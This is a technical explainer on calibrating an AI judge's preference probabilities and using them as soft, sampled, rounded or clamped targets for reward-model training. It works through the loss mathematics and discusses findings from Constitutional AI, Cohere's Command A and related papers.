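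No single way of measuring a judge's confidence is always best. Asking the judge to state its confidence worked better than log-probabilities in Landesberg's test, and slightly better for GPT-4o on JudgeBench, but worse for Mistral-Nemo. Badshah and colleagues found that stated confidence barely distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones. A developer has to test the combination of judge, prompt and data that will produce the labels.

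### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling in 2017 as a simple correction for overconfident classifiers. For a choice between two replies, let z be the log-probability of "A" minus that of "B". The corrected probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

A temperature T above 1 moves every probability toward 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves it away. The developer picks the T that minimizes the usual preference-model loss, averaged over pairs with known answers, with a target of 1 if (A) was the better reply and 0 otherwise. This requires token probabilities, but a few hundred labeled pairs are probably enough because T is the only number to fit.

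With T = 2.5, 0.55 becomes 0.52, 0.75 becomes 0.61 and 0.99 becomes 0.86. The corresponding score gaps shrink by a factor of 2.5, so the last one falls from 4.60 to 1.84. If the developer queries the labeler in both orders and averages the results, it makes sense to fit T to the average, because the preference model will be trained on that number.

The fitted temperature T depends on whether the reference labels are single votes or majority votes. Suppose a judge gives 0.90 to the more popular reply on many pairs where votes split 60/40. Fitting T to single votes gives about 5.4, which turns 0.90 into 0.60. Fitting it to majority votes pushes T toward zero and every target toward 1. Unless the developer chooses which kind of label to match, the kind in the dataset determines the targets.

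Landesberg's results show that a single temperature can be inadequate. Turning 0.98 into 0.61 takes a temperature of about 8.7, while turning 0.03 into 0.31 takes only 4.3. The judge may have favored the first reply, or the test may have counted reference ties as losses for (A). Platt scaling, which adds a fitted constant to z/T, can correct such a bias. In the middle rows of the table, (A) won less often as its probability rose. If that pattern is real, neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling can correct it.

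Temperature scaling also can't change which response the judge prefers. Landesberg tested a more flexible correction for separate quality scores, isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never decreases. Across five judges, it raised the overall correlation with the reference by about 23% on average but lowered recovery, the gain from picking the judge's favorite response, by 0.3 points. When the correction also used response length, recovery rose by 2.6 points, mainly because ties were broken, but agreement on which of two responses was better fell by 3.7 points.

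If written reasoning has pushed nearly every probability to 0.99 or 0.01, a temperature of 2.5 moves those to 0.86 or 0.14. The average confidence may then be right, but the close pairs still get the same targets as the obvious ones.

### Ensembles of judges or prompts

Another correction averages the probabilities from several judges, or from one judge with several prompts. Suppose three judges give (A) 0.99, 0.90 and 0.20. The average is 0.70. For any true answer y, the squared error of the average p̄ follows from the errors of the M individual probabilities p₁ to p_M:

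(p̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (pₘ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)².

If (A) is the better reply, the three judges have an average error of 0.217. Subtracting their disagreement, 0.125, leaves an error of 0.092 for the averaged label. The averaged label's error is never larger than the judges' average error, but it can be larger than the best judge's. Here the judge that gave 0.99 had an error of 0.0001.

The correction needs no labeled pairs, but each extra judge or prompt adds a query per pair. It also works only where the judges disagree, so it doesn't remove any bias they share. Judgments from one model under different prompts probably share more biases than judgments from different companies' models do.

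Sampling one judge repeatedly is the weakest form of this idea. Tian and colleagues found that, for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano, the share of 10 sampled verdicts had a larger calibration error than stated confidence. If a judge makes the same mistake in every sample, the wrong verdict gets a share of 1.

Tian and colleagues propose LLM-as-a-Fuser, in which several judges each give a verdict and a written critique, and another language model reads them all before deciding. Simple voting discards the critiques, so a verdict backed by a sound objection counts no more than a poorly reasoned one. They report that the method improves both calibration and accuracy over voting methods. The final model's confidence is still its own estimate, though, so a developer would need labeled pairs to check it.

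### Linear probes

Let h be the list of a judge's activations in one layer at the last token of the judgment. The linear probe of Radharapu and colleagues computes

q = w · h + b,

where q estimates the probability that the verdict is right. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimize the average of (q − y)², where y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers chose the layer with a separate validation set. They also had the judge express its uncertainty in words before the verdict, so the probe could use that too.

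The probe's training data contained about 10,200 pairs with human preferences from LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, and 12,700 pairs with a correct answer. It did not include JudgeBench or RewardBench. The table gives the expected calibration errors for two judges.

| Judge | Test pairs | Stated confidence | Majority share of 10 samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
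| Qwen 32B | Human preferences | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B | JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B | JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B | RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe did well on human preferences and on JudgeBench, but was worse than both alternatives on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probe's estimates are cautious, which makes them worse on easy pairs where the judge is nearly always right. In preference training, that caution would shrink the score gap on pairs that should have a large one. The probe also helped less with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. That model's error on human preferences was 0.171 with the probe and 0.193 with the majority share.

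Expected calibration error depends on the bins, so the researchers mainly use the Kuiper statistic, which needs none. It sorts the n verdicts from least to most confident and keeps a running total of (y − q) × q / n, where q is now the confidence from whichever method is under test. The statistic is the highest value the total reaches minus the lowest, counting the starting value of 0. For three verdicts with confidences of 0.55 (right), 0.80 (right) and 0.99 (wrong), the total goes from 0 to 0.08, 0.14 and −0.19, so the statistic is 0.33, all of it from the last verdict. By this measure, too, the probe had the lowest error for Llama 70B on human preferences and the highest for Qwen 32B on RewardBench.

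To use the probe for soft labels, the developer sets the target for (A) to q if the judge chose (A) and to 1 − q if it chose (B). When q is below 0.5, the target favors the reply the judge rejected, so a probe can reverse the judge's verdicts, unlike a temperature. The target's meaning again depends on the training labels. A probe trained on votes estimates how likely a rater is to agree with the verdict, while one trained on pairs with a correct answer estimates how likely the verdict is to be correct.

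The need for labeled data makes AI feedback less appealing. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human label, 10,200 preferences cost at least $10,000, although one probe can then serve any number of AI labels. The RewardBench results suggest that a developer should still check the probe on a few hundred labeled pairs from the preference model's training prompts and replies.

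## What a preference model learns from soft targets

The wifi pair's target for reply (A), the refusal with reasons, is 0.625 when averaged over both orders. The preference model has to learn scores from that target. According to Liu and colleagues, developers usually build one by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with a small layer that outputs a single number, the score. They then train the whole network on small batches of pairs.

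### The loss and its gradient

Let g be the score gap and p the target, and write σ(g) for the model's predicted probability that (A) is better, where σ is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). The usual loss, known as cross-entropy, is then

loss = −p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(g)) = ln(1 + e^g) − p g,

and its derivative with respect to the gap is

σ(g) − p,

the prediction minus the target. When the prediction is above the target, training lowers the score of (A) and raises the score of (B). When it is below, training does the opposite. The derivative is zero only where σ(g) = p, which means g = ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the target. The second derivative, σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), is always positive, so this is the only minimum.

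| Target for (A) | Score gap at the minimum | Push on the gap when the scores are equal | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.673 |
| 0.625 | 0.51 | 0.125 | 0.662 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 | 0.056 |
| 1 (hard label) | none | 0.50 | 0, never reached |

The third column is the size of the derivative at a gap of 0, roughly where training starts. The derivative there is about four times as large for a pair with a target of 0.99 as for the wifi pair. Soft targets therefore also weight the pairs, and early in training the model learns mostly from the ones the labeler was sure about. With hard labels, the derivative starts at the same size, 0.50, for every pair.

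With a hard label, the push to widen the gap weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero. If training changed a single pair's gap directly, in small steps proportional to the derivative, reaching a gap of 9.2 would take nearly 100 times as long as reaching 4.6. The size of the gaps under hard labels therefore depends partly on when the developer stops training.

The last column matters when reading a training curve. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the same loss for models that generate images, points out that minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the target ones. The loss equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the target, which is constant. A loss of 0.67 is almost perfect on a dataset of pairs like the wifi pair, but on a dataset of clear cases it would mean the model had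 learned almost nothing. Subtracting the average entropy of the targets from each loss makes the two losses comparable.

### Soft, sampled and rounded labels

Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs that closely resemble the wifi pair, and the labeler gives the better-explained refusal 0.625 on each of them. The developer could record the judgments in several ways:

| Label | What the dataset contains | Score gap that minimizes the loss |
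|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.625 on every pair | 0.51 |
| Sampled | 1 on about 625 pairs, 0 on the rest | about 0.51 |
| Rounded | 1 on all 1,000 pairs | none |

Sampled and rounded labels are easy to confuse because both consist of 0s and 1s, and the difference can depend only on the labeler's sampling temperature. If the labeler writes its verdict at a temperature of 1 and the software keeps only the letter, the labels are sampled. At a temperature of 0, the labeler always writes the more likely letter, so the labels are rounded. A single human vote on a pair resembles a sampled label, drawn from the population of raters.

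*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) similarly treats a binary label as a random draw from the true preference probability and a soft label as an estimate of that probability. Applying a threshold to the soft label can recover a binary label.

Soft and sampled labels have the same expected loss and gradient because, as with randomly drawn principles, the loss is linear in the target and the 0s and 1s average out to p. However, sampling adds noise. Once the gap has reached 0.51, a soft label of 0.625 doesn't push it either way, while a sampled label pushes it up by 0.375 or down by 0.625. These pushes cancel on average, but each one is large.

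With n sampled labels, the standard error of the fitted gap is about 1 / √(n p(1 − p)). For p = 0.625, that is 0.21 with 100 pairs and 0.07 with 1,000. The error is much larger for near-certain pairs, which Liu and colleagues note carry little information because p(1 − p) is close to zero. For p = 0.99 and 100 pairs, the standard error is about 1, and there is a 37% chance that every label is a 1, in which case the data don't determine a gap. A soft label of 0.99 avoids this sampling noise but passes on the labeler's overconfidence in full.

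Rounding is a different matter, since it throws the labeler's doubt away and no amount of data brings it back. One might expect rounding always to exaggerate preferences, but for a group of pairs that the preference model can't tell apart, the effect can go either way:

- If the labeler gives 0.65 on 900 of the pairs and 0.40 on 100, the average is 0.625. Rounding turns 90% of the labels into 1s, so the gap rises from 0.51 to 2.20.
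- If it gives 0.80 on 500 pairs and 0.45 on the other 500, the average is again 0.625. Rounding produces as many 0s as 1s, and the gap falls to 0.

In the latter case the labeler was fairly sure whenever it favored explanations and nearly undecided otherwise, and rounding erased the preference completely.

### One set of weights for many pairs

In practice, the wifi pair's gap comes from weights that the model also uses for every other pair, so it is not independent, as we have treated it so far. Liu and colleagues show this with a simple case where the score is a weighted sum of features that the network extracts from the prompt and response. Fitting the preference model then amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

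If the only relevant difference between (A) and (B) is that (A) explains its refusal, the model fits one weight to all pairs with that difference. Targets of 0.90, 0.625 and 0.35 on three such pairs average 0.625, and all three end up with a gap of 0.51. This averaging makes sampled labels tolerable, but it also blurs real distinctions. For example, users may welcome an explanation after a question about wifi and find it tiresome after one about something more obviously wrong, but the model can learn that only if its features separate the two situations.

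Soft targets also have to be consistent with each other for the model to fit them all. Suppose the labeler compares (A) and (B) with a third reply (C), a rude refusal, and gives (A) over (B) 0.625, (B) over (C) 0.75 and (A) over (C) 0.70. The first two targets imply score gaps of 0.51 and 1.10, which add up to 1.61, so (A) should beat (C) with a probability of 0.83. The model can't fit all three targets, and the loss is lowest when it predicts about 0.57, 0.70 and 0.75. Bai and colleagues labeled only one pair per harmlessness prompt, so conflicts like this could arise in their data only through the model's shared weights.

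*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests how label noise affects reward models by training them on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences published by Anthropic, after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 0% to 50% of the pairs. The average score gap fell by half when 16% of the pairs were swapped for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and when 33% were swapped for Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). Accuracy did not fall at the same rate as the gap.

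This roughly matches what the loss implies. Swapping a share e of the labels at random changes an average target of p to p + e(1 − 2p). At e = 0.22, a target of 0.80 becomes 0.67 and the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.70, but the target stays above 0.5, so the ranking doesn't change. A model trained on very noisy labels can therefore rank responses well while its scores are much too close together, and a developer who checks only accuracy would miss the problem.

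In the real models, label noise did more than shrink every score gap evenly. The share of preferences that flipped rose from 11% when 10% of the labels were wrong to 44% when half were wrong, and the correlation between scores and response length rose from 0.16 on clean data to 0.39 at 50% noise. With finite data, noise seems to leave more room for surface features such as length.

### Repeated passes and Command A

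An epoch is one full pass over the training data. In the first epoch, sampled labels behave like fresh random draws, and their noise averages out. In the second, the model sees the same draws again, and a large network can start to memorize that this wifi pair had a label of 1. Fitting that label means widening the gap indefinitely, while fitting a soft label of 0.625 takes a gap of only 0.51. Soft targets should therefore limit the damage from extra epochs.

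Results in practice are less encouraging than this argument. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried longer training schedules for a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, but a single epoch gave the best results. That fits the argument, because the labels were hard. But *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes a reward model that had a worse version of the same problem despite its soft targets. Cohere found that reward models memorize heavily, "causing catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data".

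Soft targets limit the gap between the two scores in each training pair, but they don't stop a network from memorizing the pairs. Once it has memorized them, training does little to preserve the general features that would help on new pairs. Many of Cohere's targets may also have been close to 0 or 1, though the report doesn't give their distribution.

Cohere's solution was to train in two stages:

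| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 4 million, of lower quality | about 350,000, of high quality |
| Source of the targets | an ensemble of reward models relabeled the pairs | strength of human preference, model ensembles, or a constant |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00004 | 0.000003 |

The model made one pass over the first set. In the second stage, gold-standard pairs got a target of 0.999 and gold-standard ties got 0.5. When an ensemble's label contradicted the human annotation, Cohere moved the pair to the first stage.

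With a target of 0.999, the loss is lowest at a score gap of 6.91, so training doesn't push the scores apart forever. For most of training, though, this target has nearly the same effect as a hard label. At a gap of 3, the gradient that widens the gap is 0.046 with a target of 0.999 and 0.047 with a target of 1. Using 0.5 for ties makes a bigger difference, because it teaches the model that some responses should score the same. Researchers did this long before AI labelers were common. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses a loss from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues that splits the target evenly when the judge has no preference.

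The finished model scored 92.7% on RewardBench. Cohere doesn't report a score for the same recipe with hard labels, so the result shows that a strong reward model can be trained on soft targets, but not how much the soft targets contributed.

### Comparisons of soft and hard labels

The best-known evidence is one sentence in the Constitutional AI paper, which says that when the labeler wrote no reasoning, soft labels "led to much better results than hard labels". The paper gives no numbers and lists this among changes that seemed, qualitatively, to make the policy's responses better and more varied. Bai and colleagues attribute the improvement to the soft labels being fairly well calibrated.

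The paper also doesn't say whether the 0s and 1s were sampled from the labeler's probabilities or rounded. Sampling would only have added noise, and it would be surprising for noise alone to cause a large effect across 182,831 pairs. Rounding discards the labeler's uncertainty, so it could more easily explain the effect. If the labels were rounded, the finding is about labelers whose uncertainty was informative, and it may not carry over to the overconfident judges of 2026.

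Lee and colleagues' comparison to distillation suggests another reason to expect soft labels to help, since a small model often learns more from a larger model's full set of probabilities than from its top choice. Their labeler was PaLM 2 Large, and their preference model started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small. This is only an argument for soft labels, and their comparison of AI and human feedback doesn't settle whether soft labels help, because the human-feedback model was trained on the original human labels, so both the labeler and the type of label changed.

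According to Apple's 2024 report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, human raters marked the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, and a soft-label loss gave stronger preferences higher target probabilities. Apple found that this loss worked better than Meta's margin-based loss for Llama 2, but the main text gives no figures. Cohere says its own loss is similar to Apple's.

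These losses use the strength of a preference in different ways. Margin loss subtracts a margin m from the gap between the two responses' scores, so training keeps widening the gap for longer when the preference is strong. The reward models released with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences, were trained with the scaled Bradley–Terry loss, which multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference. According to the dataset's documentation, earlier work found this loss better than both the plain loss and the margin version. Label smoothing, by contrast, ignores strength and replaces every hard label of 1 with 1 − α, for example 0.9.

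| Loss for a pair where (A) is preferred | Derivative with respect to the gap | Gap at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Soft target p | σ(g) − p | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
| Margin m | σ(g − m) − 1 | none |
| Scaled by m | m (σ(g) − 1) | none |
| Label smoothing α | σ(g) − (1 − α) | ln((1 − α) / α), the same for every pair |

Only a soft target teaches the model that a weak preference is weak. With a margin or a scaled loss, training still widens the score gap in favor of a "negligibly better" response without limit, though with less force.

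Label smoothing is often also called "soft labels", which makes the literature confusing. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports an experiment on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences. With hard labels, the training loss on these pairs quickly dropped to 0 while the loss on held-out data rose, which suggests the model was learning surface patterns. With smoothed labels, the training loss couldn't reach 0 and the reward model did significantly better. Smoothing also helped with noisy pairs, as long as the developer could identify them accurately. *GRAM* (2025) calls smoothing critical for its own reward models, although it notes that the technique has generally not helped language models much.

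These results support capping the gap. They provide little evidence about whether a judge's own probabilities are worth using, because every smoothed pair gets the same target regardless of the probability the judge gave it. A fair test would be to train one preference model on the judge's probabilities and another on the same probabilities shuffled among pairs with the same verdict, so that both have the same cap on average.

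The closest controlled test from 2025 favors hard labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares hard and soft labels for training models that score each step of a mathematical solution. To label a step, the researchers had a model complete the solution eight times from that point. The soft label was based on how often the completions succeeded, and the hard label marked the step as right or wrong. The two did about equally well on unfiltered data, but hard labels did substantially better after the researchers filtered out unreliable examples.

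They argue that a step is either correct or not, so labeling a correct step 0.6 only teaches the model to confuse good steps with bad ones. Eight completions also give a crude estimate, with a standard error of up to 0.18. Neither problem applies in the same way to the wifi pair, because people disagree about which refusal is better and reading token probabilities involves no sampling. But some preference data is like mathematics in having a correct answer. If one of two responses contains a factual error, a target of 0.70 reflects the labeler's ignorance, and a target of 1 would train the preference model better if the labeler favors the correct response.

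Few controlled experiments compare soft and hard labels for preference models trained on an AI judge's probabilities. None from 2025 or 2026 seems to report results for soft, sampled and rounded labels side by side, although anyone who has stored the probabilities could easily run that comparison.

### Loss functions for noisy labels

Another approach is to keep the labels and change the loss. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the true probability. Cross-entropy and squared error are both proper. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses squared error on soft labels to reproduce the fraction of people who prefer each response. The usual approach instead treats minority votes as noise around one underlying reward. According to the paper, any proper loss would work.

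Squared error is minimized at the same gap as cross-entropy but has a different gradient, 2(σ(g) − p) σ(g)(1 − σ(g)). Suppose the model confidently favors (A), with a gap of 4.60, but the target is 0.01. The gradient is 0.98 for cross-entropy and only 0.02 for squared error. The smaller gradient limits the harm from a mistaken label, but it also slows correction when the model is wrong.

Absolute error, the plain distance between the prediction and the label, is popular for noisy data and is not proper. Take sampled labels with p = 0.625 and a prediction of q. The expected error is

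0.625 (1 − q) + 0.375 q = 0.625 − 0.25 q,

which is lowest at q = 1. Absolute error on sampled labels thus leads to the same place as rounding. This is why it resists noise: it treats the 37.5% of labels that favor (B) as errors and overrules them. If they are errors, that is what the developer wants. If they express real doubt about a close pair, the doubt is gone. With soft labels, absolute error settles on the median of the targets in a group of similar pairs, whereas cross-entropy settles on the mean.

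Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, compared cross-entropy with absolute error for training a preference model on an AI judge's labels. The judge, a vision-language model, picked which of two pictures of a simulated robot arm was closer to a goal such as opening a drawer. The robot learned about equally well with either loss on all four tasks.

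The labels were very poor. Across these tasks the judge was right on 48% to 59% of pairs, while always picking the first image would have been right on 49.5%. At least 80% of the judge's verdicts favored the second image. Müller and Kudenko suspect that this position bias explains the tie. They showed the images in random order, so the bias produced equally many wrong labels in each direction, and under cross-entropy these conflicting labels pull the scores together.

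Shrunken scores did no harm in this test because the scores were hints added to a separate reward for finishing the task, in a form that can't change which behavior is best. In RLAIF the preference model's score is usually the whole reward, so its scale matters. The test also used verdicts extracted from text, with no probabilities, and on two of the four tasks the labels were no better than chance, so no loss function could have learned much from them.

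## Clamping probabilities to a middle range

Clamping moves any probability outside a fixed range to the nearest end of that range, which limits how confident a label can be. In 2022, Bai and colleagues clamped the labels their feedback model gave after written reasoning, nearly all of which were close to 0 or 1.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tested two ranges for clamping the labeler's probabilities. Clamping to 20–80% improved results slightly, and clamping to 40–60% improved them further, so the paper used 40–60% for its main results with chain-of-thought reasoning. Without clamping, the policy learned to give "more extreme responses". The paper doesn't define "extreme", but the term may refer to the harsh or accusatory replies that over-trained policies gave.

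*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* lists clamping among strategies that "qualitatively" seemed to lead to more diverse and better responses. It reports no win rates or harmlessness scores comparing models trained on clamped and unclamped labels, and no results for a range narrower than 40–60%.

The reported scores don't show whether clamping helped, hurt or had no effect. Crowdworkers found the policy trained on clamped labels with reasoning slightly less helpful and slightly more harmless than the policy trained on soft labels without reasoning. But the two sets of labels also came from different feedback models, a helpful RLHF model for the clamped labels and a pretrained model for the soft ones.

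### What clamping does to a target

For a range from 1 − c to c, the clamped target is

min(c, max(1 − c, p)),

where p is the feedback model's probability for reply (A) and c is 0.6 for the 40–60% range. The score gaps are the log-odds of the targets:

| Probability for (A) | Target, 20–80% | Target, 40–60% | Gap, unclamped | Gap, 20–80% | Gap, 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
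| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 4.60 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −4.60 | −1.39 | −0.41 |

After reasoning, the feedback model gave the wifi refusal that explains itself a probability of 0.99. Clamping lowers this to 0.60, and the score gap the preference model should learn falls from 4.60 to 0.41. Anthropic also measures its models with Elo ratings, a chess system in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) equates one point of preference-model score with about 174 Elo points. At that rate, clamping shrinks the explained refusal's advantage from about 800 Elo points to about 70.

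Clamping probably improves the target for the wifi pair, since both replies refuse and the preference between them should be mild. But if another pair compared a refusal with step-by-step instructions for breaking into the network, the feedback model would again give the better reply about 0.99, and clamping would again reduce it to 0.60. The preference model would then have the same target for preferring a refusal to hacking instructions as for preferring an explained refusal to a curt one.

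Clamped targets can also contradict each other. If the labeler prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, all three targets are 0.60. A target of 0.60 corresponds to a score gap of about 0.405, so the first two targets together imply a gap of 0.81 between A and C, and a probability of 0.69 that A beats C. The loss is lowest when the model predicts about 0.57, 0.57 and 0.63. The gap between A and C is then larger than a target of 0.60 implies, because clamping limits the scores only indirectly, through the targets.

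### Clamping as label smoothing

When the feedback model's probabilities are all near 0 or 1, clamping to 40–60% turns each into 0.4 or 0.6, which is the same as label smoothing with α = 0.4. Each target then records only which reply the labeler picked. A labeler that stays uncertain on some pairs after reasoning, as Llama-3.1-8B did in tests by Wang and colleagues, would still produce some targets between 0.4 and 0.6.

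Write y for the verdict, 1 for (A) and 0 for (B). The clamped target is then

0.4 + 0.2y = 0.2 × y + 0.8 × 0.5.

Because the preference model's loss is linear in the target, the loss for a clamped pair splits the same way:

clamped loss = 0.2 × (loss with the hard label) + 0.8 × (loss with a target of 0.5).

A pair clamped to 40% or 60% acts like a hard-labeled pair with weight 0.2, plus a pull toward equal scores with weight 0.8. The same weights describe a labeler that flips a coin on 80% of pairs and is always right on the rest. For a 20–80% range, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

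One bit per pair doesn't mean that the preference model can learn only one bit about each kind of pair. Suppose it sees many pairs like the wifi pair, and the labeler favors the explained refusal on some share of them. The gap that minimizes the loss depends on that share:

| Share of verdicts for the explained refusal | Gap, hard labels | Gap, 20–80% | Gap, 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
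| 67% | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 100% | none | 1.39 | 0.41 |

The gaps in the last column are small but correctly ordered, so a preference model trained on clamped labels can learn that some preferences are stronger than others. This works only if the labeler's verdicts vary across similar pairs. If it gives the same verdict every time, close and obvious cases both end up in the bottom row.

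### Clamping before or after averaging

The order of clamping and averaging changes the result. In the earlier example, three reasoning traces for the wifi pair ended with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 for (A), which average 0.663. Clamping each trace first gives 0.60, 0.60 and 0.40, which average 0.533. The score gap drops from 0.68 to 0.13, even though the traces are the same.

If the developer averages first and then clamps, the target is 0.60. But there is much less reason to clamp an average of several traces, because it already reflects any disagreement among them.

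The same problem comes up when a developer asks the labeler about a pair in both orders. If the probabilities for one reply are 0.99 and 0.40, clamping first gives 0.60 and 0.40, which average to 0.50, an exact tie. Averaging first gives 0.695, which clamping lowers to 0.60. A developer who wants to clamp should therefore do it last.

Bai and colleagues appear to have used one trace per pair, since they say soft labels would have required several. In that case, the preference model averaged the clamped labels across similar pairs. If two thirds of the sampled traces favored explained refusals, the model would have learned a probability of about 0.533.

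### Clamping compared with temperature scaling

Temperature scaling could also turn 0.99 into 0.60, but it would take a temperature of 4.60 / 0.41, or about 11.3 before rounding the two gaps. That is much higher than the 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues needed for their RLHF policy. The two methods treat the other probabilities very differently:

| Original probability | Clamped to 40–60% | Temperature of 11.3 |
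|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.9999 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the probabilities, so a pair at 0.90 still gets a weaker target than a pair at 0.99. It also nearly erases moderate preferences, turning 0.75 into 0.52. Clamping leaves probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 unchanged and moves the rest to the nearer limit, so 0.90 and 0.99 both become 0.6.

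The choice between clamping and temperature scaling depends on whether the differences among extreme probabilities are meaningful. If the labeler answers directly, the difference between 0.90 and 0.99 may well reflect how much better one reply is. If it reasons in writing first, the difference between 0.99 and 0.9999 probably has more to do with how plainly the reasoning stated which reply was better. Temperature scaling would preserve that difference, giving the 0.9999 pair a gap of 0.81 and the 0.99 pair a gap of 0.41, while clamping would remove it.

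Clamping also works with labelers that return only a verdict, because it turns a label of 1 into 0.60, whereas temperature scaling leaves that label at 1 at any temperature. It needs no labeled data if the developer is willing to choose the range by intuition, as Bai and colleagues seem to have done.

### Why 0.60 isn't a calibrated probability

A target of 0.60 is calibrated for a group of pairs only if the labeler's choice is right on 60% of them. If the labeler is right on 80%, the target should be 0.80, and a label clamped to 0.60 is underconfident. The clamped label trains the model toward a reward gap of 0.41, the log-odds of 0.60, when a gap of 1.39 would match the labeler's accuracy.

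An underconfident label can be less harmful than an overconfident one. Under cross-entropy, always using 0.60 gives a lower loss than always using 0.99 when the labeler is right on less than about 88% of pairs. Under squared error, the threshold is 79.5%. For a labeler that is right 80% of the time, the squared error is 0.196 with 0.99, 0.200 with 0.60 and 0.160 with the calibrated 0.80, so clamping from 0.99 to 0.60 slightly increases the error.

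Bai and colleagues compared clamping to 40–60% with clamping to 20–80%. By the same calculation, cross-entropy is lower at 0.60 than at 0.80 only if the labeler is right on less than about 71% of pairs. So if the narrower range worked better only because its confidence matched the labeler's accuracy more closely, their labeler must have been rather inaccurate on the training pairs.

A probability of 0.60 could be close to calibrated, depending on whose judgments count as right. In their earlier paper, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, although they suspected that the sample was unusually poor. An AI labeler that judged exactly like the researchers would match a single crowdworker about 63% of the time, so 0.60 would be close to calibrated by that standard. But the feedback model's job was to apply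 written principles, and the researchers wanted to move away from the crowdworkers' harmlessness votes, which had rewarded evasive answers. If the standard is correct application of the principles, 0.60 would be the right number only by coincidence.

### Three explanations for the improvement

Clamping may have helped because it removes false certainty. When the labeler gives 0.99 for two nearly equal refusals, the preference model learns a large difference that doesn't exist, whereas with a target of 0.60 it learns only a small one. This explanation fits the wifi pair well. If it is right, properly calibrated labels should do at least as well as clamped ones, and probably better, because they would keep the large gaps on obvious pairs.

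The benefit may instead have come from a smaller reward scale. Training on unclamped labels can produce reward gaps 11 times as large as training on clamped ones, and larger rewards push the policy further from its starting point under the same KL penalty. Bai and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning hyperparameters as in their earlier work, where human votes supplied all the preference labels, so they apparently didn't adjust the penalty for AI labels.

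Human votes produce moderate score gaps even when the labels are hard, because raters disagree. If 70% of raters prefer explained refusals, the hard labels on many such pairs average 0.70, and the gap is 0.85. In the earlier paper, preference models trained on binary helpfulness votes were very well calibrated. An AI labeler that gives 0.99 to explained refusals every time produces a gap of 4.60, about five times the 0.85 from human votes. Clamping reduces it to 0.41, about half the human gap.

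The third possibility is that clamping reduced the weight of the AI's harmlessness labels relative to the human helpfulness labels. Both were used to train a single preference model, and they often conflict. In the earlier paper, preference models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other.

The human labels in *Constitutional AI* were almost certainly hard, because it reuses helpfulness data and a training process that treated preferences as binary. Crowdworkers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest preference and treated the rest as equally important, with no ties. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives the loss as ln(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)), where r is a response's score. This is cross-entropy with a target of 1.

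The size of the difference is easy to estimate at the start of training, when each pair's push on its score gap is the distance between its target and 0.5. Multiplying that by the roughly 135,000 human and 183,000 AI comparisons gives the AI's share of the total push:

| AI labels | Push per AI pair | Push per human pair | AI share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 57% |
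| Clamped to 20–80% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 45% |
| Clamped to 40–60% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 21% |

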